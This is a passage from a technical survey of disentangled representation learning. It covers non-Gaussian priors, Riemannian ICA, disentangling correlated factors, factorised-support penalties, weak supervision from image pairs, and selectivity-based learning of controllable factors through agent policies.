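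In simulations with 25 sources, flows with a Laplace prior reached an MCC of 0.95 on one kind of mixture, compared with 0.42 for Gaussian sources. Smooth activations also mattered. With five sources, a tanh network reached 0.94, while one with LeakyReLU units, whose slope changes abruptly, reached 0.14.

Bounded sources were less successful. Triangular and truncated Laplace distributions also have kinks, so the theorem covers them, but both scored only about 0.4. Manring and Huang explain that on a bounded range, smooth networks can approximate any smooth map, including the entangled ones, as closely as we like. The theorem rules out the entangled maps themselves but not close approximations, and training cannot separate the two. This is a problem for the square on a grid, whose position is always bounded.

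Manring and Huang ran two experiments on real data. In the first, they trained ten flows on the daily returns of 15 stocks. The average MCC between the sources found by different runs was 0.87 with a Laplace prior and 0.52 with a Gaussian one. This measures only stability, since runs can agree on the wrong sources. In the second, they trained a VAE with a Laplace prior and 128 latent variables on celebrity photographs, and report that many of the variables had a clear meaning across faces. They could not score these variables because the true factors were unknown. A researcher can test whether the densities of learned variables have a kink, but the model's prior pushes them towards one, so finding it is weak confirmation.

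### Coordinates around one data point

All these methods assume that one mixing function describes the whole data set. Cunningham (2026), in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, drops this assumption and looks for factors around one data point at a time. The method needs the density of the data and a metric, which is a rule for measuring distances near each point. The metric could come from a pretrained encoder, so that two images count as close if their codes are close.

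The shortest paths leading out from a point give a local coordinate system that is unique up to rotation. When factors are independent, the mixed second derivatives of their log-density are zero, a property that Lin's count of unknowns also uses. In flat space, the method therefore chooses the rotation that makes the log-density's matrix of second derivatives diagonal. In curved space, it first subtracts a correction for the curvature.

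In the square's condition with variances 4 and 1, the second derivatives of the log-density along the true axes are −1/4 and −1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees produces a mixed derivative of magnitude 0.375, so the method can detect the rotation. In the condition with equal variances, the matrix of second derivatives is diagonal in every orientation, so the method cannot identify the true axes. In general, the result is unique up to order and sign only if the diagonal entries all differ.

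Cunningham tested the method on simulated data in about 32 dimensions, on spheres, tori and two other curved spaces. It recovered the sources with an MCC of 1.00 in every case, while linear ICA ranged from 0.38 to 0.99 depending on how the observations were represented. However, Cunningham gave the method the true metric and density, which nobody has for real images. The method also failed when samples lay too far from the chosen point for the shortest paths to be unique.

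The condition concerns second derivatives at a single point, so it is necessary but not sufficient for independence. For a typical pretrained image encoder, the calculation requires third derivatives of the network and a formula for the density of images. Cunningham considers this too computationally demanding at present and leaves a scalable version to future work.

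## What happens when the true factors are correlated

Most of the methods described so far assume that the true factors are independent, either across all images or within each condition that an auxiliary variable defines, but real factors are often correlated. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2021) gives the example of height and foot length. Tall people tend to have long feet, but we think of these as two factors because we can imagine someone's feet being longer while their height stays the same. A model that sees only photographs may instead learn a single "size" variable.

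An auxiliary variable can sometimes explain the correlation. If height and foot length were correlated only because both depend on age and sex, they would be independent among people of the same age and sex, and iVAE could use age and sex as its $u$. Often nobody has recorded such a variable, or it explains only part of the correlation.

### Why a factorised prior favours a mixed code

Let $a$ be height and $b$ foot length, both jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The covariance of $a + b$ and $a - b$ is the variance of $a$ minus the variance of $b$, which is 0, so the sum and the difference are independent. After division by $\sqrt{2}$, their variances are 1.9 and 0.1. If we rescale both to variance 1, we get the code

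$$h_1 = \frac{a + b}{\sqrt{2 \times 1.9}}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{a - b}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.1}}.$$

This representation matches the standard VAE prior exactly, but it is entangled because the first variable is overall size and the second is how tall someone is for their foot length.

No code with independent variables can give height and foot length their own variable. If $h_1$ is an invertible function of $a$ and $h_2$ is an invertible function of $b$, they have the same total correlation as $a$ and $b$, about 0.83 nats. An independent code can keep one of the factors, as in $a$ and $(b - 0.9a)/\sqrt{0.19}$, but then the other variable is a mixture of $a$ and $b$.

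A model with the disentangled code $(a, b)$ and a factorised prior generates samples in the wrong proportions. In the data, people one standard deviation above average in both height and foot length are about 13,000 times as common as equally tall people whose feet are one standard deviation below average, but the model generates both equally often.

Träuble and colleagues state the general result as their Proposition 1. Suppose the prior is factorised, the true factors are dependent, and some smooth invertible map turns the factors' distribution into the prior. Then a model can match the data distribution only if its code is entangled, and some entangled code does match it. The argument has three steps:

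1. A code $h(s)$ and a prior $p(h)$ together imply a distribution over the factors, $p_\theta(s) = p(h(s))\,|\det J_h(s)|$.
2. If the decoder is otherwise correct and each image determines its factors, the model's average log-likelihood falls short of the best possible value by $\mathrm{KL}(p^*(s)\,\|\,p_\theta(s))$, where $p^*(s)$ is the true distribution.
3. In a disentangled code, each latent variable depends on one factor, so $|\det J_h|$ is a product of one-factor terms. The prior is also a product, so the factors are independent under $p_\theta(s)$. They are dependent under $p^*(s)$, so the divergence is positive.

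For height and foot length, the disentangled code falls short by at least 0.83 nats per image. This is worse than the case of independent factors in Locatello and colleagues' theorem, where the disentangled code scores the same as infinitely many entangled ones. With correlated factors, it scores lower than some of them, and more data only makes the mixed code's advantage clearer.

When the true factors are correlated, the total correlation penalty in FactorVAE and β-TCVAE also discourages disentanglement. For height and foot length, it penalizes a code that represents the two separately more than one that mixes them into independent variables, and a larger weight increases the difference.

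### Testing VAEs on correlated images

Proposition 1 concerns the best possible likelihood, so a VAE's other biases might still favour the true factors. To test this, Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models, of which 2,880 learned from single images without labels. These 2,880 used the same six VAE methods as Locatello and colleagues' study, with six regularisation strengths per method and five seeds per strength.

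The images came from dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, a set of images of a robot arm. In each training set, Träuble and colleagues correlated one pair of factors by sampling from

$$p(c_1, c_2) \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{(c_1 - \alpha c_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ puts the two factors on the same scale. All other factors stayed independent and uniform. They set $\sigma$ to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.7 of the factors' range, and a smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation. For finely spaced values, these settings give correlations of roughly 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2.

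They used a graph to measure how entangled each pair of factors was. They trained a predictor to recover the factors from the code, then drew an edge between each latent variable and each factor, weighted by how much the predictor relied on that variable for that factor. They then deleted edges with weights below a threshold. A pair's score is the highest threshold at which the two factors are still connected through shared latent variables, so a higher score means the pair is harder to separate. The table gives the correlated pair's score, averaged over 180 models, with the median for the other pairs in brackets.

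| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| MPI3D: two movements of the arm | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |
| Shapes3D: object colour and size | 0.29 (0.07) | 0.28 (0.07) | – | – |
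| Shapes3D: object colour and viewing angle | 0.25 (0.10) | 0.23 (0.09) | – | – |

Entanglement rises with correlation in every data set, but the effect is large only on Shapes3D. The models separated the factors of the other two sets less well to begin with, so correlation had less room to make the separation worse. Träuble and colleagues conclude that the methods still work when correlations are weak, at $\sigma = 0.7$ or above.

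FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, the two methods that directly penalise total correlation, changed the most. For object size and viewing angle, FactorVAE's score rose from 0.03 without correlation to 0.48 at $\sigma = 0.2$, and β-TCVAE's rose from 0.05 to 0.41. Of the six methods, these two had the lowest scores without correlation and the highest with it.

The learned codes also resembled the sum and difference in the Gaussian example. In the best model on the strongly correlated Shapes3D images, one latent variable followed the main line of the correlation, so size and angle changed together. Another followed the direction across that line, in which the data varied much less.

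When Träuble and colleagues computed the usual disentanglement scores over all factors, they found no clear trend with correlation strength, partly because the scores average over many factors that the models had separated. When they computed the scores for the correlated pair alone, only DCI tracked how entangled the two factors were.

An entangled code can still be useful for new combinations of factors. That same model correctly reconstructed objects whose combination of size and angle had essentially zero probability in training. The codes for these objects extended the grid formed by the training codes, so the model had learned how size and angle affect an image, although it had not given each its own variable.

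### Whether to keep the correlation

If future data will resemble the training data, a model should learn the correlation. Overall size accounts for 95% of the combined variance of height and foot length, so it summarizes them efficiently. Knowing someone's height reduces the error variance in predicting their foot length from 1 to 0.19. A model that has learned the correlation also generates people with realistic proportions.

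Träuble and colleagues give three reasons to separate factors even when they are correlated. The correlation may change, for example if the training data cover one age group and the test data another. We may want to change one factor by itself, or generate a rare combination. We may also need a decision not to depend on a protected attribute, such as sex. They measured unfairness as how much predictions of one correlated factor varied with the other, and found that it rose with the strength of the correlation.

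These aims conflict only because the prior is factorised. A model could keep height and foot length in separate latent variables and represent their correlation in a learned joint prior. It would generate realistic people, and a user could still change one variable at a time. But a flexible prior can fit the distribution of an entangled code equally well, so likelihood no longer favours either code. The model needs another requirement that the true factors satisfy and the mixed ones do not.

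### Requiring every combination to be possible

One candidate is independent support, also called factorised support. The support of a distribution is the set of values that can occur. It is factorised if any value of one variable can occur with any value of the others, however rarely. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of animals and backgrounds. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow on sand is possible.

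Suppose the square on the grid usually appears near the diagonal but can appear in any of the 121 positions. Then x and y are correlated, yet every pair of values occurs, so the code (x, y) has factorised support. The code (x + y, x − y) doesn't, because x + y is 0 at one position and x − y is 10 at another, but no position gives both.

Roth and colleagues turned this into a training penalty called Hausdorff factorised support (HFS). If $S$ is the set of codes that occur and $S^\times$ the set of all combinations of their coordinates, the Hausdorff distance between them is

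$$d_H = \max_{h \in S^\times}\, \min_{h' \in S}\, \lVert h - h' \rVert.$$

HFS penalizes the distance from the most isolated combination of latent values to the nearest real code. This distance is 0 for (x, y) and about 7.1 for (x + y, x − y), the distance from (0, 10) to (5, 5). In training, HFS estimates it from a batch of codes, for two latent variables at a time, and adds up the results. The model must also reconstruct its input, because otherwise it could reduce the distance to 0 by giving every image the same code.

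Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models, some on data with several pairs of correlated factors and some on data with one confounder, a factor correlated with all the others. They set $\sigma$ to 0.1 for the pairs and 0.2 for the confounder. The table gives median D scores, multiplied by 100, on test images with uncorrelated factors.

| Data set | Method | No correlation | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs | Confounder |
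|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | β-VAE | 70.7 | 71.6 | 55.6 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Shapes3D | β-VAE with HFS | 91.2 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 47.9 | 63.5 |
| dSprites | β-VAE | 32.2 | 9.5 | 7.5 | – | 11.4 |
| dSprites | β-VAE with HFS | 49.9 | 19.7 | 17.3 | – | 15.8 |
| MPI3D | β-VAE | 25.6 | 20.5 | 23.6 | 11.6 | 11.8 |
| MPI3D | β-VAE with HFS | 32.8 | 28.4 | 28.0 | 14.3 | 16.1 |

HFS helped in every setting, but the scores on dSprites and MPI3D stayed low. On MPI3D the best value of β was 0, which removes the factorised prior. The distance on the training data also tracked disentanglement on the test data, though less closely when the factors were strongly correlated, so it is one of the few quantities that could help choose a model without labels.

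These data sets hardly satisfy the assumption, though. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a combination of opposite extremes is $e^{-50}$ times as likely as a matching pair, so in practice it never appears. HFS must therefore have helped even when some combinations were missing from the data.

Factorised support also cannot identify the factors by itself. The code made of y and the remainder of x + y after division by 11 uses all 121 combinations, so its Hausdorff distance is 0 as well. Roth and colleagues rely on the biases of the encoder and decoder to exclude such codes. Wang and Jordan had already reached the same principle from a causal definition of disentanglement, and they prove an identifiability result in *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021). But Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues point out in *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) that the proof relies on a strong assumption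 about the mixing function, and that Wang and Jordan's method does not enforce this assumption.

The theorem for dependent factors in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* combines factorised support with orthogonal columns. Each condition excludes codes that the other allows. For a ball on a rectangular field, polar coordinates also have orthogonal columns, but factorised support excludes them because the largest possible distance from the centre depends on the angle, so not every combination of distance and angle can occur. In the paper's simulations, flows with the orthogonality penalty and a learned joint prior recovered dependent factors about as well as independent ones. The simulated factors had factorised support by design, so this tests the theorem but not how often real data satisfy its conditions. Correlation also does not affect the criteria of Matthes and colleagues,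 which concern only how factors act on the pixels.

In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, Jung, Lee and Hong (2025) swap random latent variables between the codes of two images and decode the result into a new image. They train the model so that a pretrained diffusion model rates this image as realistic and the encoder recovers the swapped code from it. On standard image sets, whose factors are independent, their method had the highest DCI score for separating attributes such as colour among the methods they compared. On correlated data, it depends on the diffusion model rating rare combinations of factors as realistic.

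Barin Pacela and colleagues look for "cliffs", places where the density of a factor changes abruptly, instead of assuming factorised support. For example, if a data set includes only people taller than 160 cm, the density of height jumps at 160 cm for every foot length. In a code that mixes height and foot length, the jump would lie along a slanted line. Their method, Cliff, rewards sharp jumps in the density of each latent variable at locations that do not depend on the other variables. It scored higher than the baselines on all the benchmarks they tried. The theory requires such jumps to exist, and it guarantees recovery only of the interval between jumps in which each factor lies, not its exact value.

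### Independence after conditioning on a factor

Another option is to compare only images that share the value of one factor. Among people of the same height, the first variable of the code $(a, b)$ is constant, so it is independent of the second. In the code of sums and differences, both variables depend only on foot length within this group, so each determines the other. Requiring conditional independence therefore selects the disentangled code, which requiring marginal independence would rule out.

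Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, use the past as a substitute for factor labels. They require each latent variable to be independent of the others given its own previous value and the agent's previous action. They trained agents on simulated control tasks where an object's colour was correlated with properties such as joint positions, then changed the correlation. Without further training, these agents earned 77% more reward on average than agents trained with the underlying algorithm alone. In theory the condition should cover the whole history, but a single step worked well and was easier to learn.

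Labels can also be too coarse. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (Hu and Chen, 2026) considers data on people's movements, labelled by activity and person. Within "walking", one person may mostly stroll and another mostly walk briskly. If we force the activity and person variables to be independent within the "walking" data, at least one must lose information. Hu and Chen's method therefore alternates between clustering the codes within each activity and training for independence within each cluster. Across seven data sets, it was on average 7.8% more accurate than the best competing method when correlations changed or the test data were unfamiliar.

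### Correcting a trained model with a few labels

Träuble and colleagues tried a simpler use of labels. After training, they found the two latent variables that best predicted the correlated factors, fitted a linear regression to predict the factors from these variables, and replaced the variables with the regression's predictions. A linear map is enough for height and foot length, since $a$ and $b$ are weighted sums of $h_1$ and $h_2$.

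With 100 labelled images, about 0.02% of Shapes3D, the entanglement score for object size and viewing angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at $\sigma = 0.2$ and from 0.26 to 0.10 at $\sigma = 0.4$. More labels made little difference.

Linear regression fails if the two factors are spread over more than two latent variables, or if a factor such as colour has no natural order. A small neural network with 1,000 labels did better for colour, reducing the score for colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16. The labelled images in that test came from a distribution without the correlation, and somebody would have to collect or select such images.

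### Learning from pairs of images

Instead of labels, a learner can use pairs of images that share most of their factors, such as neighbouring frames of a video. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello et al., 2020) proves that knowing how many factors changed between the images, but not which ones, is enough to disentangle them. The theorem assumes independent factors, so it does not cover the correlated case.

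Suppose the square moves from (3, 5) to (8, 5), and the learner is told that one factor changed. It may let one latent variable differ between the images but must give the other the same value in both. The code (x, y) allows this without loss. In the code (x + y, x − y), both variables change, from (8, −2) to (13, 3). If we average the second variable to 0.5, the decoder draws the first square at (4.25, 3.75) instead of (3, 5).

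Their algorithm, Ada-GVAE, estimates which variables changed:

1. Encode both images and compute, for each latent variable, the KL divergence between its two distributions.
2. Treat a variable as shared if its divergence is below the midpoint between the smallest and the largest.
3. Replace the two distributions of each shared variable by their average.
4. Decode both images and train with the β-VAE objective.

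The midpoint rule does not detect every mixed code. If two variables mix the factors evenly, both change by similar amounts, and the rule can classify both as changed. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the method works on correlated data.

Träuble and colleagues trained 360 models on Shapes3D pairs that differed in one random factor. If this was one of the correlated factors, they drew its new value from those that usually occur with the other factor's value, so the pairs preserved the correlation. For example, if height and foot length had a correlation of 0.9, foot length at a fixed height would vary with a standard deviation of 0.44, compared with 1 across all heights. The models were much better disentangled than those trained on single images, and often reached a perfect DCI score at every correlation strength. Unfairness also fell sharply, sometimes to zero.

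They trained another 1,020 models on pairs that an intervention could produce. If a hidden common cause produces the correlation, an intervention can set either factor to any value, so they drew the changed factor uniformly. If one factor causes the other, changing the cause while holding the effect fixed can produce any combination of the two, but changing only the effect can't, because its value still depends on the cause. The results were equally good in both cases, even at $\sigma = 0.1$ in the causal one.

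All of these pairs came from simulated images in which the experimenters controlled every factor. Träuble and colleagues suggest video of a moving robot arm as a natural source of such pairs, but note that nobody may be able to produce them for attributes like a person's sex or race.

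## Learning features together with the policies that change them

In those last experiments, a simulator supplied pairs of images that differed in one factor. An agent can make its own pairs by acting, but it has no labels showing which factors an action changed. To address this, Bengio, Thomas and co-authors trained the encoder together with one policy for each latent variable.

### Selectivity

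Suppose the encoder outputs $K$ latent variables $f_1(o), \dots, f_K(o)$. The policy $\pi_k(a \mid o)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ after seeing image $o$. If $o'$ is the next image, Bengio and colleagues define the selectivity of latent variable $k$ as

$$\mathrm{sel}(o, a, k) = \mathbb{E}_{o' \mid o, a}\left[\frac{|f_k(o') - f_k(o)|}{\sum_{k'} |f_{k'}(o') - f_{k'}(o)|}\right].$$

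The expectation matters only if the same action can have different results. Selectivity is 1 when variable $k$ is the only one that changes, and the selectivities of all $K$ variables for one action add up to 1.

If the square's code is (x, y) rotated by an angle $\theta$, pushing the square one pixel to the right changes the first variable by $\cos\theta$ and the second by $\sin\theta$. The first variable therefore has selectivity $1/(1 + \tan\theta)$ for angles up to 90 degrees. An upward push gives the second variable the same selectivity.

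| Rotation | Change after a push to the right | Selectivity of $h_1$ | Sum for both variables, each with its best push | Total correlation, normal factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 10° | (0.98, 0.17) | 0.85 | 1.70 | 0 |
| 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

The last column assumes that x and y are independent normal variables with equal variance. The rotated coordinates are then also independent, so a criterion based on independence gives all three codes the same score. Selectivity distinguishes the codes because it depends on how the square moves, not on how often each position occurs.

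Selectivity depends on the relative scale of the latent variables, so an entangled code can score high. In the code (y, (x − y)/10), a push to the right changes only the second variable, so its selectivity is 1. An upward push changes the first variable by 1 and the second by 0.1, so the first has selectivity 1/1.1, or 0.91. The average of 0.95 is higher than that of the 10-degree rotation, even though the second variable depends equally on both positions. Only a disentangled code reaches exactly 1 for both variables, but shrinking the second variable further brings this entangled code as close to 1 as we like.

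Selectivity also doesn't fix the order of the values. If we number the eleven columns of the grid in a scattered order, a sideways push still changes only $h_1$. Bengio and colleagues also describe a directed version, which drops the absolute value in the numerator, so a policy earns a reward only by increasing its variable. This favours the natural order, because in a scattered order several columns have a higher number than both their neighbours, and no push can increase $h_1$ from there. In the natural order, $h_1$ can't be increased only from the column at one edge.

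### Training the encoder and the policies

Selectivity alone gives the code no reason to record anything that the agent cannot change, so the loss combines it with reconstruction. In *Independently Controllable Factors*, Thomas, Bengio and co-authors minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert o - g(f(o)) \rVert^2\Big] \;-\; \lambda \sum_k \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\sum_a \pi_k(a \mid o)\,\mathrm{sel}(o, a, k)\Big].$$

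The weight $\lambda$ sets how much selectivity counts in the loss. With perfect reconstruction and the best single push for each variable, the loss is $-2\lambda$ for the code (x, y), $-1.70\lambda$ when that code is rotated by 10 degrees and $-\lambda$ when it is rotated by 45 degrees. The reconstruction term is 0 in all three cases, so only the selectivity term distinguishes them.

Each round of training has five steps:

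1. Take an image $o$ from the environment.
2. Adjust the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction error.
3. For each latent variable $k$, draw an action from $\pi_k$, observe the next image $o'$, and compute the selectivity.
4. Adjust the encoder to increase this selectivity, by backpropagation through the codes of both images.
5. Adjust the policy to make actions with high selectivity more likely.

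Step 5 treats selectivity as the reward in a reinforcement learning problem. Thomas, Bengio and co-authors use the REINFORCE estimator, which needs only sampled actions and their rewards. For a policy with parameters $\theta_k$, the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_k}\big[(\mathrm{sel}(o, a, k) - b(o))\,\nabla_{\theta_k} \log \pi_k(a \mid o)\big].$$

The baseline $b(o)$, for example the average reward, makes the estimate less noisy without changing its expected value.

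Suppose the code is already (x, y) and $\pi_1$ chooses each of the four pushes with probability 1/4. For $h_1$, left and right have selectivity 1, and up and down have selectivity 0. With a baseline of 0.5, the signal is +0.5 for each sideways push and −0.5 for each vertical push, so the policy shifts towards sideways pushes.

The encoder can't improve the code until the policies begin to differ. If both policies are uniform, the selectivities of $h_1$ and $h_2$ add up to 1 for every push, whatever the code, so no rotation is better than another. When the code is rotated 10 degrees from the axes, the selectivity of $h_1$ is 0.85 for sideways pushes and 0.15 for vertical ones. $\pi_1$ therefore moves towards sideways pushes, and turning the code towards the axes then improves the encoder's objective. At exactly 45 degrees, every push has a selectivity of 0.5 for both variables, so uniform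 policies stay uniform. Random starting weights make exactly 45 degrees unlikely, but the learning signal is weak near that angle.

Bengio and colleagues used the logarithm of selectivity in their first version, which makes the start of training harder. Under uniform policies, the average log-selectivity of $h_1$ is −1.03 at 10 degrees and −0.69 at 45 degrees, so mixing the factors initially increases the encoder's objective. Their policies started out uniform but still quickly concentrated on single actions.

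### The square and the two digits

In the basic experiment, Thomas, Bengio and co-authors used directed selectivity and gave the network four latent variables and four policies. After training, two variables followed the square's horizontal position in opposite directions, and the other two did the same for its vertical position. Each policy had learned to push the square in one of the four directions.

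With two mirrored variables per factor, selectivity can't reach 1. A push to the right raises one variable and lowers its mirror image by the same amount, so the selectivity is 0.5. Rotating the code by 45 degrees reduces this to 0.25, because a push then changes all four variables. The unrotated code therefore still scores higher, though the gap is smaller.

They also made the environment unreliable, so that with probability $p$ the chosen push had no effect or a random push replaced it. With a smaller learning rate, the method still recovered the two positions at values of $p$ up to 0.5. This is unsurprising, because replacing the chosen push with a random one half the time halves the differences in selectivity between codes but doesn't change their order. A policy that always tries to go right still moves the square sideways 75% of the time. In a code with one variable per factor, the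 selectivity of $h_1$ falls from 1 to 0.75 for (x, y) and from 0.85 to about 0.68 at 10 degrees, and stays at 0.5 at 45 degrees.

Bengio and colleagues had earlier tried a richer set of eight actions, including two identical "down" actions, a diagonal move down and to the right, and two actions that changed the square's colour. Each policy again settled on one action. The two "down" actions had the same selectivity, so the policy for moving down could settle on either.

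Thomas, Bengio and co-authors removed the reconstruction term to test whether selectivity works without it. The images now contained two handwritten digits, one always odd and the other always even, and eight actions moved them separately. For each of the four coordinates, at least one latent variable varied almost linearly with the true value. Training took longer than with reconstruction. Selectivity can supply a learning signal by itself because a variable that never changes scores 0, and two variables that follow the same factor split the score.

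Sawada (2018), in *Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World*, reimplemented the method with a controllable 3×3-pixel square and moving obstacles in 24×24-pixel images. Each of the four latent variables had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with one of the square's coordinates in one environment and about 0.97 in another. Its correlation with the other coordinate was 0.13 or less. The latent variables did not represent the obstacles, which the agent could not move.

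These tests are small, and Thomas, Bengio and co-authors judged the codes by regression slopes and plots, not by scores such as the mutual information gap. Opinions of the result differ. In *From Pixels to Factors*, which presents a successor method, Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025) write that the earlier work had "limited success" in aligning the code for a 2D grid with the true coordinates.

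### The actions determine the factors

Suppose the agent can push the square only diagonally. A push up and to the right raises x and y by 1 each. In the code (x, y), both variables change equally, so each has selectivity 0.5. In the code (x + y, x − y), the first variable changes by 2 and the second stays the same. A push down and to the right changes the second variable by 2 and leaves the first the same. The code that was worst with straight pushes is now the best, although the images and the square are the same.

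The table gives the average selectivity of the two latent variables when each policy uses the best push for its variable.

| Available pushes | (x, y) | (x + y, x − y) | (y, x − y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Four diagonals | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Straight pushes, plus up-right | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| All eight | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding one diagonal push is enough to create a tie in selectivity, because in the code (y, x − y), a push to the right changes only x − y, and a push up and to the right changes only y. With all eight pushes, selectivity does not distinguish among the three codes.

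Longer policies have the same effect as extra actions. If a policy takes two steps before we compare the codes, it can go right and then up, which adds 2 to x + y and leaves x − y unchanged. The code (x + y, x − y) then has selectivity 1 even if the agent has only straight pushes, so the preference for x and y depends on the four pushes and on the rule that a policy acts once.

An agent that moves only diagonally can control x + y and x − y separately, so the result is correct in the agent's terms. It is a problem if we want the factors a person would name.

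Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, turned this dependence into theorems for a related method. Their learner sees images before and after unknown shifts of the factors. It guesses a shift $\delta'_k$ in the code for each true shift, and trains the encoder so that

$$f(o'_k) = f(o) + \delta'_k.$$

The guesses must span the whole code space, because otherwise an encoder that maps every image to 0 would satisfy the equation with guesses of 0. The mixing function must be one-to-one and equal to its Taylor series near each point, and the learner must know the number of factors. The factors may have any continuous distribution, so they needn't be independent. If there are as many linearly independent shifts as factors, the code is a linear mixture of the factors plus a constant. If every true shift changes one factor and every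 guess changes one latent variable, the code matches the factors up to order and scale.

With diagonal shifts, the same guesses lead to the wrong code. Suppose the true shifts are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the learner guesses (1, 0) and (0, 1). The code ((x + y)/2, (x − y)/2) then satisfies the equation exactly. The learner can't detect the error because it receives only images, not the true shifts.

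Shifts that change several factors at once can still be informative if they overlap in different ways. Ahuja and colleagues consider two balls, where ball $i$ has horizontal position $x_i$ and vertical position $y_i$. If each shift changes both coordinates of one ball, the learner can separate the balls but not the coordinates of each ball, so the first latent variable has the form $a_1x_1 + a_2y_1 + a_3$. If other shifts change both horizontal positions together, or both vertical positions, the same variable must also have the form $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_3$. Both expressions can hold for every arrangement of the balls only if $a_2 = b_2 = 0$, so the variable depends only on $x_1$. The learner must know which shifts affect the same group of factors, but it doesn't need to know which factors are in the group.

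They tested this on 64×64-pixel images with two, three or four balls. When each shift moved one ball along one axis, the mean correlation coefficient was between 0.975 and 0.994. When each shift changed two coordinates, it fell to 0.71 for two balls, which is the value for a fully mixed pair of coordinates. It rose to 0.86 when the shifts covered every possible pair of coordinates.

Actions can also define the factors without changing them. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (Muñoz-Gil, Nautrup and colleagues, 2026) treats an action as an experiment on an object whose hidden properties stay fixed. The model predicts the outcome of each experiment and adds noise to the latent variables that aren't needed for that prediction, so the variables separate according to which experiments depend on them.

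In one test, the object had a mass $m$ and a charge $q$. One action hit it with a heavier, uncharged object, and the other switched on an electric field. The model learned $m$ and $q/m$, not $m$ and $q$. The collision depends only on the mass, and the path in the field depends only on the ratio, so neither experiment isolates the charge. When an uncontrolled magnetic field affected both experiments, both latent variables became mixtures of mass and charge.

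### Naming a factor with a vector

One policy per latent variable suits a world with a small, fixed set of factors. But if the objects in a scene vary, it is unclear which object variable 3 should refer to. In *Independently Controllable Factors*, Thomas, Bengio and co-authors relate this to the binding problem, the difficulty of representing a red circle and a blue square so that they aren't confused with a blue circle and a red square. They propose replacing the number $k$ with a learned vector $\phi$ that identifies a factor, but consider the underlying problem unsolved.

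A generator network $\Phi(h, z)$ takes the current code $h$ and random noise $z$ and outputs a vector $\phi$. The policy network takes $\phi$ as input, so different vectors produce different behaviour. In a room with a light switch, for example, one vector might represent the light, and the policy given that vector would toggle the switch.

A score $A(h', h, \phi)$ measures how well the change from $h$ to $h'$ matches the vector. Thomas and colleagues use this score in a general form of selectivity:

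$$\mathcal{S}(h, \phi) = \mathbb{E}_{h' \mid h, \phi}\left[\log \frac{A(h', h, \phi)}{\mathbb{E}_{\phi'}[A(h', h, \phi')]}\right].$$

The denominator averages the score over other vectors that the generator could have produced, so a vector does well if it matches the change its own policy caused better than those alternatives do.

The numbered version is the special case where $\phi$ is a vector with a 1 in position $k$ and 0 elsewhere, each $k$ is equally likely, and $A = \phi^\top |h' - h|$. The numerator is the change in variable $k$, and the denominator is the average change over all $K$ variables. If each action has only one possible result, $\mathcal{S}$ equals $\log K + \log \mathrm{sel}$. Sawada derived a similar formula, $\log(1/K + \mathrm{sel})$, where the $1/K$ avoids taking the logarithm of 0.

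In the main experiment, Thomas and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel instead:

$$A(h', h, \phi) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h' - (h + \phi) \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This score is close to 1 when the vector predicts the change in the code and falls towards 0 as the prediction gets worse. It depends only on a distance, so it doesn't change when the code and the vectors are rotated together. With this score, selectivity favors separate directions in the code space, whether or not they line up with the latent variables.

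### A lower bound on mutual information

Thomas and colleagues relate selectivity to $I(\phi; h' \mid h)$, the mutual information between the vector and the next code, given the current one. It measures how well an observer who sees the result of a policy could tell which vector the agent was following. The derivation starts from a formula for the KL divergence by Donsker and Varadhan:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sup_T\; \mathbb{E}_p[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_q[e^T].$$

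1. The mutual information is the average, over results $h'$, of the divergence between $p(\phi \mid h', h)$ and $p(\phi \mid h)$. These are the probabilities of each vector after and before we see the result.
2. Apply the formula to this divergence, with $T = \log A$. The two terms combine into the logarithm of the ratio in $\mathcal{S}$.
3. The formula takes the best possible function $A$. A score that the model can actually compute gives the same value or a lower one.

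The result is

$$I(\phi; h' \mid h) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \mid h}\big[\mathcal{S}(h, \phi)\big].$$

Summing this over the steps of a trajectory also bounds the directed information from the vectors to the codes. Directed information measures how strongly one sequence causally influences another.

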